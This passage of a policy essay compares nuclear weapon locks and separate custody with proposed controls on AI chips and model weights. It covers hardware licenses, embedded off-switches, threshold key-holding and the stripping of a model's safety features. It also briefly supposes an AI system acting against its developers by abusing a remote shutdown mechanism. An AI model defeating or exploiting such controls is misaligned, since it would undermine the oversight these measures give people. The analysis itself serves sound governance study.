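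Pakistan's strongest protection in peacetime was probably also its simplest, which was to store its weapons in parts. Lewis reported in 2010 that Pakistan kept the fissile cores apart from the rest of the weapons, and the weapons apart from their aircraft and missiles, at perhaps half a dozen sites. About 10,000 troops guarded its nuclear facilities. India had gone further by giving the parts to different civilian agencies, whereas in Pakistan one military body, the Strategic Plans Division, guarded them all. Pakistan's arrangement therefore protected well against a thief or a rogue missile crew, but much less against a conspiracy among the division's leaders.

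This history is some evidence against the claim that locks lead to deployment. Pakistan began describing its codes in the early 2000s and was still storing its weapons in pieces years later. The pressure to assemble them came from the possibility that India's larger army would overrun them or its aircraft would destroy them. Kidwai told a journalist that, however far apart the parts were, "the weapons will be ready to go in no time". Lewis thought the main danger would come when the weapons were being readied, because Pakistan would suspend its normal procedures and might give commanders the codes in case communications failed.

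He also feared that American help could bring the moment closer. If Pakistani leaders came to believe the cooperation had revealed where their weapons were, they might disperse them early in a crisis or quietly keep a few assembled at all times, out of fear of the United States rather than confidence in the locks.

Lewis was writing shortly before Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile. Narang expects Nasr crews to receive warheads early in a war, which would strain Pakistan's controls because the code would then be the main barrier left. The code helps only while headquarters withholds it, but the missile is meant to stop an armored advance and is of little use if the code arrives too late. Pakistan has both a strong neighbor and domestic threats to its regime. Arceneaux expects the first to push a state toward early readiness and the second to push it toward tighter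 control. If Nasr batteries stay in their garrisons without warheads, the strain is still mostly hypothetical.

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 did not resolve the question. India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defense minister then said no meeting had taken place. There was no public sign that Pakistan had handed warheads to its missile units.

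That November, Pakistan amended its constitution to create the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister must appoint someone from the army, on the recommendation of the army's chief. The army already operated most of the missiles. If its officers now also have more influence over the codes, the locks will restrain the army's missile batteries about as well as before but will be less of a restraint on the army's leaders.

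The next candidates for help with locks may be American allies. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) judged that the risk of more states seeking nuclear weapons was rising. Dalton (2026) notes that some advocates now argue that more nuclear-armed allies would serve American interests, a view he considers wishful thinking. The treaty article that applies to helping Pakistan would also apply to helping such an ally. Because the treaty's cutoff is fixed at 1967, the ally would remain a non-nuclear-weapon state even if it left the treaty and tested a bomb. American engineers could tell it what is already public, but providing a design or a device would reopen the dispute between Miller and the four officers. NATO's arrangements avoid these difficulties when an American lock is on an ally's soil, because the United States owns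 the weapon and keeps the code.

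## Which model fits cryptographic controls on AI

Some AI policy researchers want to adapt the permissive action link (PAL) for AI. The most capable AI models come from training runs, computations that use thousands of specialized chips at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests building those chips so that a risky training run could not start until several parties had approved it, and cites the PAL as its precedent.

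Under the proposal, the chips would begin a planned run only after every party had signed it with its own cryptographic key. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. The paper called the idea speculative, said that only extreme scenarios might justify it, and acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that controls built into chips would work.

The comparison between cryptographic controls on AI and PALs is looser than it looks. Sastry and colleagues describe a PAL as a system that needs several authorized people to unlock a weapon, but a typical PAL needs only the right code. Their description is closer to the two-person rule. A chip that needed signatures from several organizations would have at least as much in common with India's division of its weapons between two civilian agencies as with a PAL. The proposal that brought PALs into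 the debate over AI was therefore partly a proposal for separate custody.

### From a license to an off-switch

The simplest lock for a chip is a hardware license, a signed digital permission. Without it, the chip will not run, or will run only in a limited way. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketched, a small separate processor on the chip stores the license and checks that it is genuine and still in date. A regulator decides whether to renew the license, and the manufacturer delivers the renewal. If no renewal comes, the chip stops or slows down. New rules about permitted uses could reach the chip as updates to its built-in software.

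Remote attestation lets someone confirm a chip's identity and what software it is running from far away. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software, signs the fingerprint and the number together, and returns the result. The inspector compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't reuse an old report. Attestation alone doesn't stop anyone from using the chip. It becomes part of a lock only if someone responds to a bad or missing report by withholding something the owner needs, such as the next license.

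Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a much sturdier lock. An earlier design of his used security hardware that chips already contain, which would make it the fastest to introduce but possibly too weak against a sophisticated opponent. The new design, published in September 2025, scatters thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some minor operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Like a well-placed nuclear lock, it sits on a path that every use must take. Authorization works as follows:

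1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, who plays the part of the code-holder.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to produce a license that is valid for that nonce alone.
4. The block checks the license with a public key built into its circuits and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
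5. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops working, and the chip stops being useful.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Nobody has to send a shutdown command, which would never reach a chip that a thief had shielded and disconnected. Soviet blocking devices similarly closed again automatically after a set time. But Soviet leaders would have opened them only in a war or a grave crisis, whereas an AI chip has to be unlocked repeatedly for years.

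The private key never leaves the authorizer, so someone who takes the chip apart finds no code inside it. Bellovin advised the same approach for nuclear locks. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. He designed the system mainly to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. He treats stopping a government with its own chip engineers as a more ambitious goal.

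### What exists in December 2026

Most of the working technology can only report on chips. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center chips support attestation, which customers use mainly to check a rented machine before trusting it with private data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips. It also said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

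EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but would not always show which side of a border a chip is on. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

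| Measure | Status | Can it stop a chip from running? |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | In use on more than 100,000 chips | No |
| Remote attestation | Built into recent data-center chips | Only if someone acts on the report |
| License using existing security hardware | Published design | Yes |
| Embedded off-switch | Published design, using known kinds of circuit | Yes |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Proposal | Yes |

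No company is publicly known to have made an AI chip with an embedded off-switch. Petrie expects designing and making one to take years, and replacing the chips already in use to take longer. Until then, an unlocked chip will usually be available to anyone who can buy or steal one.

### Five key-holders

Whoever signs the licenses has power over every locked chip. Petrie leaves open how the authorizer should decide, but he recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys. Threshold authorization enforces this cryptographically by requiring the keys of at least *k* out of *n* holders for an action. In one common version, each holder has a share of a signing key that nobody holds in full. Any *k* shares can produce a valid signature, but fewer are useless.

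Suppose there are five holders, each reachable 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. The chance of reaching exactly four is 33 percent, and of reaching exactly three, 7 percent. Adding these up gives the chance that each rule would work on a given day.

| Keys needed | Chance of reaching enough holders | Days a year without enough | Refusals that block approval | Holders who could misuse the keys together |
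|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 149 | 1 | 5 |

In general, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block an approval. With five holders, the number needed to approve and the number needed to block always add up to six, so raising the approval threshold makes the keys harder to misuse but approval easier to block. This is an exact form of the always/never dilemma. Sastry and colleagues wanted every party to sign, which corresponds to the bottom row. That might work for one exceptional training run a year, but it would be unworkable for chips that need permission every day.

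Longer licenses would help. If each license lasted a week and the holders tried to renew it daily, a chip would stop only after seven failures in a row. Even with all five keys required, that would happen only about once in 500 weeks, assuming a failure one day didn't make a failure the next day more likely. But a stolen chip would also keep running for up to a week, and no license length would solve the problem of a holder who can be reached but refuses to renew.

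The number of licenses is a separate problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second. No committee could review each one. The key-holders would have to approve a customer or a general policy and let computers sign the licenses. If they almost always approve, they could easily end up like the last civilian custodians of American bombs, with a formal veto they are not in the habit of using.

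### The case for a lock

AI chips have much in common with the American weapons in Europe that led to the first PALs. They are countable, because a few companies make nearly all of them and they are a tiny share of the industry's output. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 AI chips for data centers were less than one percent of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They are also dispersed, often in places where the controlling government has no staff and does not fully trust the people in charge.

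A lock in the hardware suits that problem better than guards do, because it goes wherever the chip goes and needs no one to watch it. To guard its exported chips, a government would have to post custodians in private data centers all over the world, and they could not protect chips that never arrived there. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China.

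A delay may also be more useful for chips than it was for warheads. Ukraine's dispute with Russia lasted longer than outsiders expected the locks on its missiles to hold, and the warheads would have stayed dangerous for years. Chips lose their importance faster. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, a stolen batch's share of the total would fall to an eighth of its original level after 30 months. A lock that held for two or three years might keep thieves out of the competition to train the most capable models.

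The lock would do less to keep any particular capability from the thieves. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given quality, so a group that finally unlocked old chips might be able to train models as good as, or better than, the best ones at the time of the theft. The lock only postpones the danger if a certain level of capability is dangerous even after others have surpassed it.

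The lock's failures also do more harm than in the nuclear case. A warhead that stays locked by mistake in peacetime harms nobody, and General Lemnitzer's fear that troops would be left with useless weapons applied only in a war. Chips that stay locked by mistake could stop a hospital's or a bank's software at any time. This is a strong reason to limit licensing to very large groups of chips, where the risk from AI is probably greatest and fewer bystanders depend on the result.

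### The case for separate custody

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored as a file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. An inventory would reveal a missing warhead but not a copied file. The copy will run on any suitable hardware, including chips sold before their manufacturer began fitting locks, so locks on other chips would not prevent its use.

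Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. They conclude that controls on computing hardware could not reliably stop someone from running a few copies of a small model. Supporters of locks can fairly reply that a few copies are much less dangerous than a hundred thousand working together, which would still need many chips. The lock would then limit the scale of the misuse but not recover the model file.

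It therefore matters a great deal who possesses the weights. Under separate custody, no organization would have both the weights and the chips to run them at scale. Sastry and colleagues discuss a partial version of this, in which an international laboratory modeled on the physics center CERN would train advanced models and either let outsiders use them remotely or transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. They call a secure transfer of this kind "an extremely challenging problem".

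Physical separation doesn't suit a commercial AI service, for the same reason that separate custody ended for missiles. A model that serves the public has its weights loaded on chips at all hours, like a warhead that is permanently mated to its missile. Separation does suit models that a company is still testing or has decided not to release, because nobody needs an answer from them within seconds.

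Encryption can extend the separation a little. A custodian could encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a chip whose attestation report showed that it was running approved software. The data center's owner would then hold a file it could not read. This arrangement is reasonable, but it is another lock, because the custodian has to rely on the chip's security.

The other argument for separate custody is that a sole key-holder could misuse the key. A single company or government that signed all the licenses could approve its own training runs and refuse its competitors'. It could also threaten to switch off an ally's data centers during a trade dispute. The lock would not restrain it, just as a code kept at Strategic Air Command headquarters could not have restrained General Power. Separate custody spreads that power among organizations, but it also gives more of them a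 chance to obstruct. Sastry and colleagues accept that a veto over technical progress could itself give each party that holds one enormous power.

### Keys in the hands of rivals

A third view is that the two models partly overlap. If rival bodies hold the shares of a threshold key, each can withhold something the others need, just as India's two agencies could. On this view, threshold authorization is separate custody carried out by cryptography. It also avoids the worst drawback of the physical version, the delay and risk of transporting weapon components, because an approval can be sent across the world in a second.

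This is right about the power to refuse, but that power depends on the holders' independence. If one president can dismiss the heads of all five agencies, a rule that needs three keys, or even five, gives little protection against that president. A single cause could also sway every holder at once, as it could two guards from the same unit. The Soviet command system of August 1991 may have been an example, a two-of-three threshold scheme with a plotter among its holders.

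Who holds the keys can matter more than how many the rule requires. If American bodies hold two keys, Chinese bodies hold two and a neutral organization holds one, a three-key rule lets either country approve a training run with the neutral party's help, over the other's objection. A four-key rule requires at least one key from each country, so either can block any approval. Each government might accept such a rule for a jointly owned facility, or for training runs above some very high limit. But neither is likely to accept it for data centers it depends on if the chips need constantly renewed approval to keep running, because a deadlock would shut them down.

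The third view is weaker on possession. A Soviet custodian who refused to release a warhead kept it behind his own fence, but when a key-holder refuses a license, the applicant still has the chip and can spend as long as he likes trying to defeat its controls.

A key-holder also cannot easily tell what he is approving. Everyone in a missile's chain of command knows what launching it means, and the hard part is establishing whether the order is genuine. But a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one from outside. Sastry and colleagues write that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI". To decide well, the key-holders would need details that the developer wants to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, might help, but applying them to training runs is still a research problem. The basic off-switch controls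 only whether a chip runs at all, though Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks.

Chips and weights probably need different controls. A lock whose keys belong to several independent bodies is the best fit for chips, because nobody can guard so many machines in so many places. For weights, there is no good substitute for keeping the file away from unauthorized people.

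### When AI can find flaws in cryptography

Unlike a warhead, an AI model can help someone look for weaknesses in the mathematics on which its lock depends. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results that researchers had obtained with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

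In their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. No public information connects the findings to locks on chips or nuclear weapons.

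The difficulty of replacing a lock built into hardware matters to the analogy. Petrie's main design checks licenses with an elliptic-curve signature, an older kind of cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. A website can change its cryptography with a software update, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. But the factory fixes a security block's method and public key in the circuit, and a chip sold in 2027 might still be working in 2032.

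Petrie foresaw a version of this problem. He recommends using several kinds of security block in each chip, with different algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers. A few blocks would use a long list of secret bits, also held by the authorizer, instead of cryptography. The HAWK result makes that advice look better, since HAWK was itself a new scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Replacing one old algorithm with one new one would have left the lock dependent on the mathematics behind a single algorithm.

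A controller also has to decide which warnings to believe. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours. Subtler improvements are much harder to check. A computer-checkable proof helps, but human experts often still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. A regulator might therefore have to decide whether to replace a generation of chips based on a finding that very few people can judge.

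In a more hopeful comment, quoted by Willison (2026), Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time, because the world is already changing its public-key algorithms. Unless AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography relies, the methods that survive should deserve more confidence than the old ones did. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that testing their models before release gives defenders time to act. This optimism is probably right about cryptography in the long run, but it is less reassuring for locks, because chips made before the mathematics settles will keep the cryptography they were built with.

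A lock on chips also creates a target that nuclear locks do not. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. Jamming a PAL disables one weapon, but an attacker who stops the renewal of licenses might disable every chip that depends on them.

### Selling locked chips abroad

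On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had a "backdoor" that outsiders could use. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

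Pakistan had the same fear about American PALs, and a seller's denial can do little to relieve it. A published design and independent inspection of the chips would be more convincing. Petrie accepts that outsiders could trust his off-switch only after a detailed investigation of its design, its manufacture and the handling of its keys. But such an investigation would show only that the chip contains no hidden switch, and China would presumably object to the disclosed one as well.

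Giving the buyer one of five keys would not protect it from being cut off. The buyer could help block other people's licenses, but it could not stop others from blocking its own. To prevent that, it would need enough keys to approve a license alone, and then the lock would no longer restrain it. Threshold authorization is therefore attractive to a country worried about what others might train, but offers little to one worried about losing access.

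A large country such as China can also buy fewer locked chips if it distrusts them, and invest in its own. Pakistan had no similar option. It could turn down an American lock and keep its unlocked bomb, but it could not have bought a better one elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions on chips already encourage this kind of investment and could eventually produce a separate supply chain, with no American locks. The lock model for exported chips works only while the seller's chips are good enough for buyers to accept the lock.

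Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a much milder measure than an off-switch. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips had been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would allow periodic audits as one method. Rehman objects that smugglers could prepare for an audit they expected, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice. This is a fair criticism of any arrangement that relies on audits alone.

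The industry has disagreed, at least in public, over whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Representative Bill Foster, who said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing. Still, his account is easy to believe, because less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require its own location tool for some foreign customers.

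The bill was close to passing by early December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other bills to the annual defense bill, and that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. One of the other bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the second would restrict equipment for making advanced chips. Congress had not yet voted on the package. None of the tracking methods described in these reports would let anyone switch off a chip remotely. If the bill becomes law, the United States will have a better idea of where its exported chips are, but the chips will not be under coded locks or separate custody.
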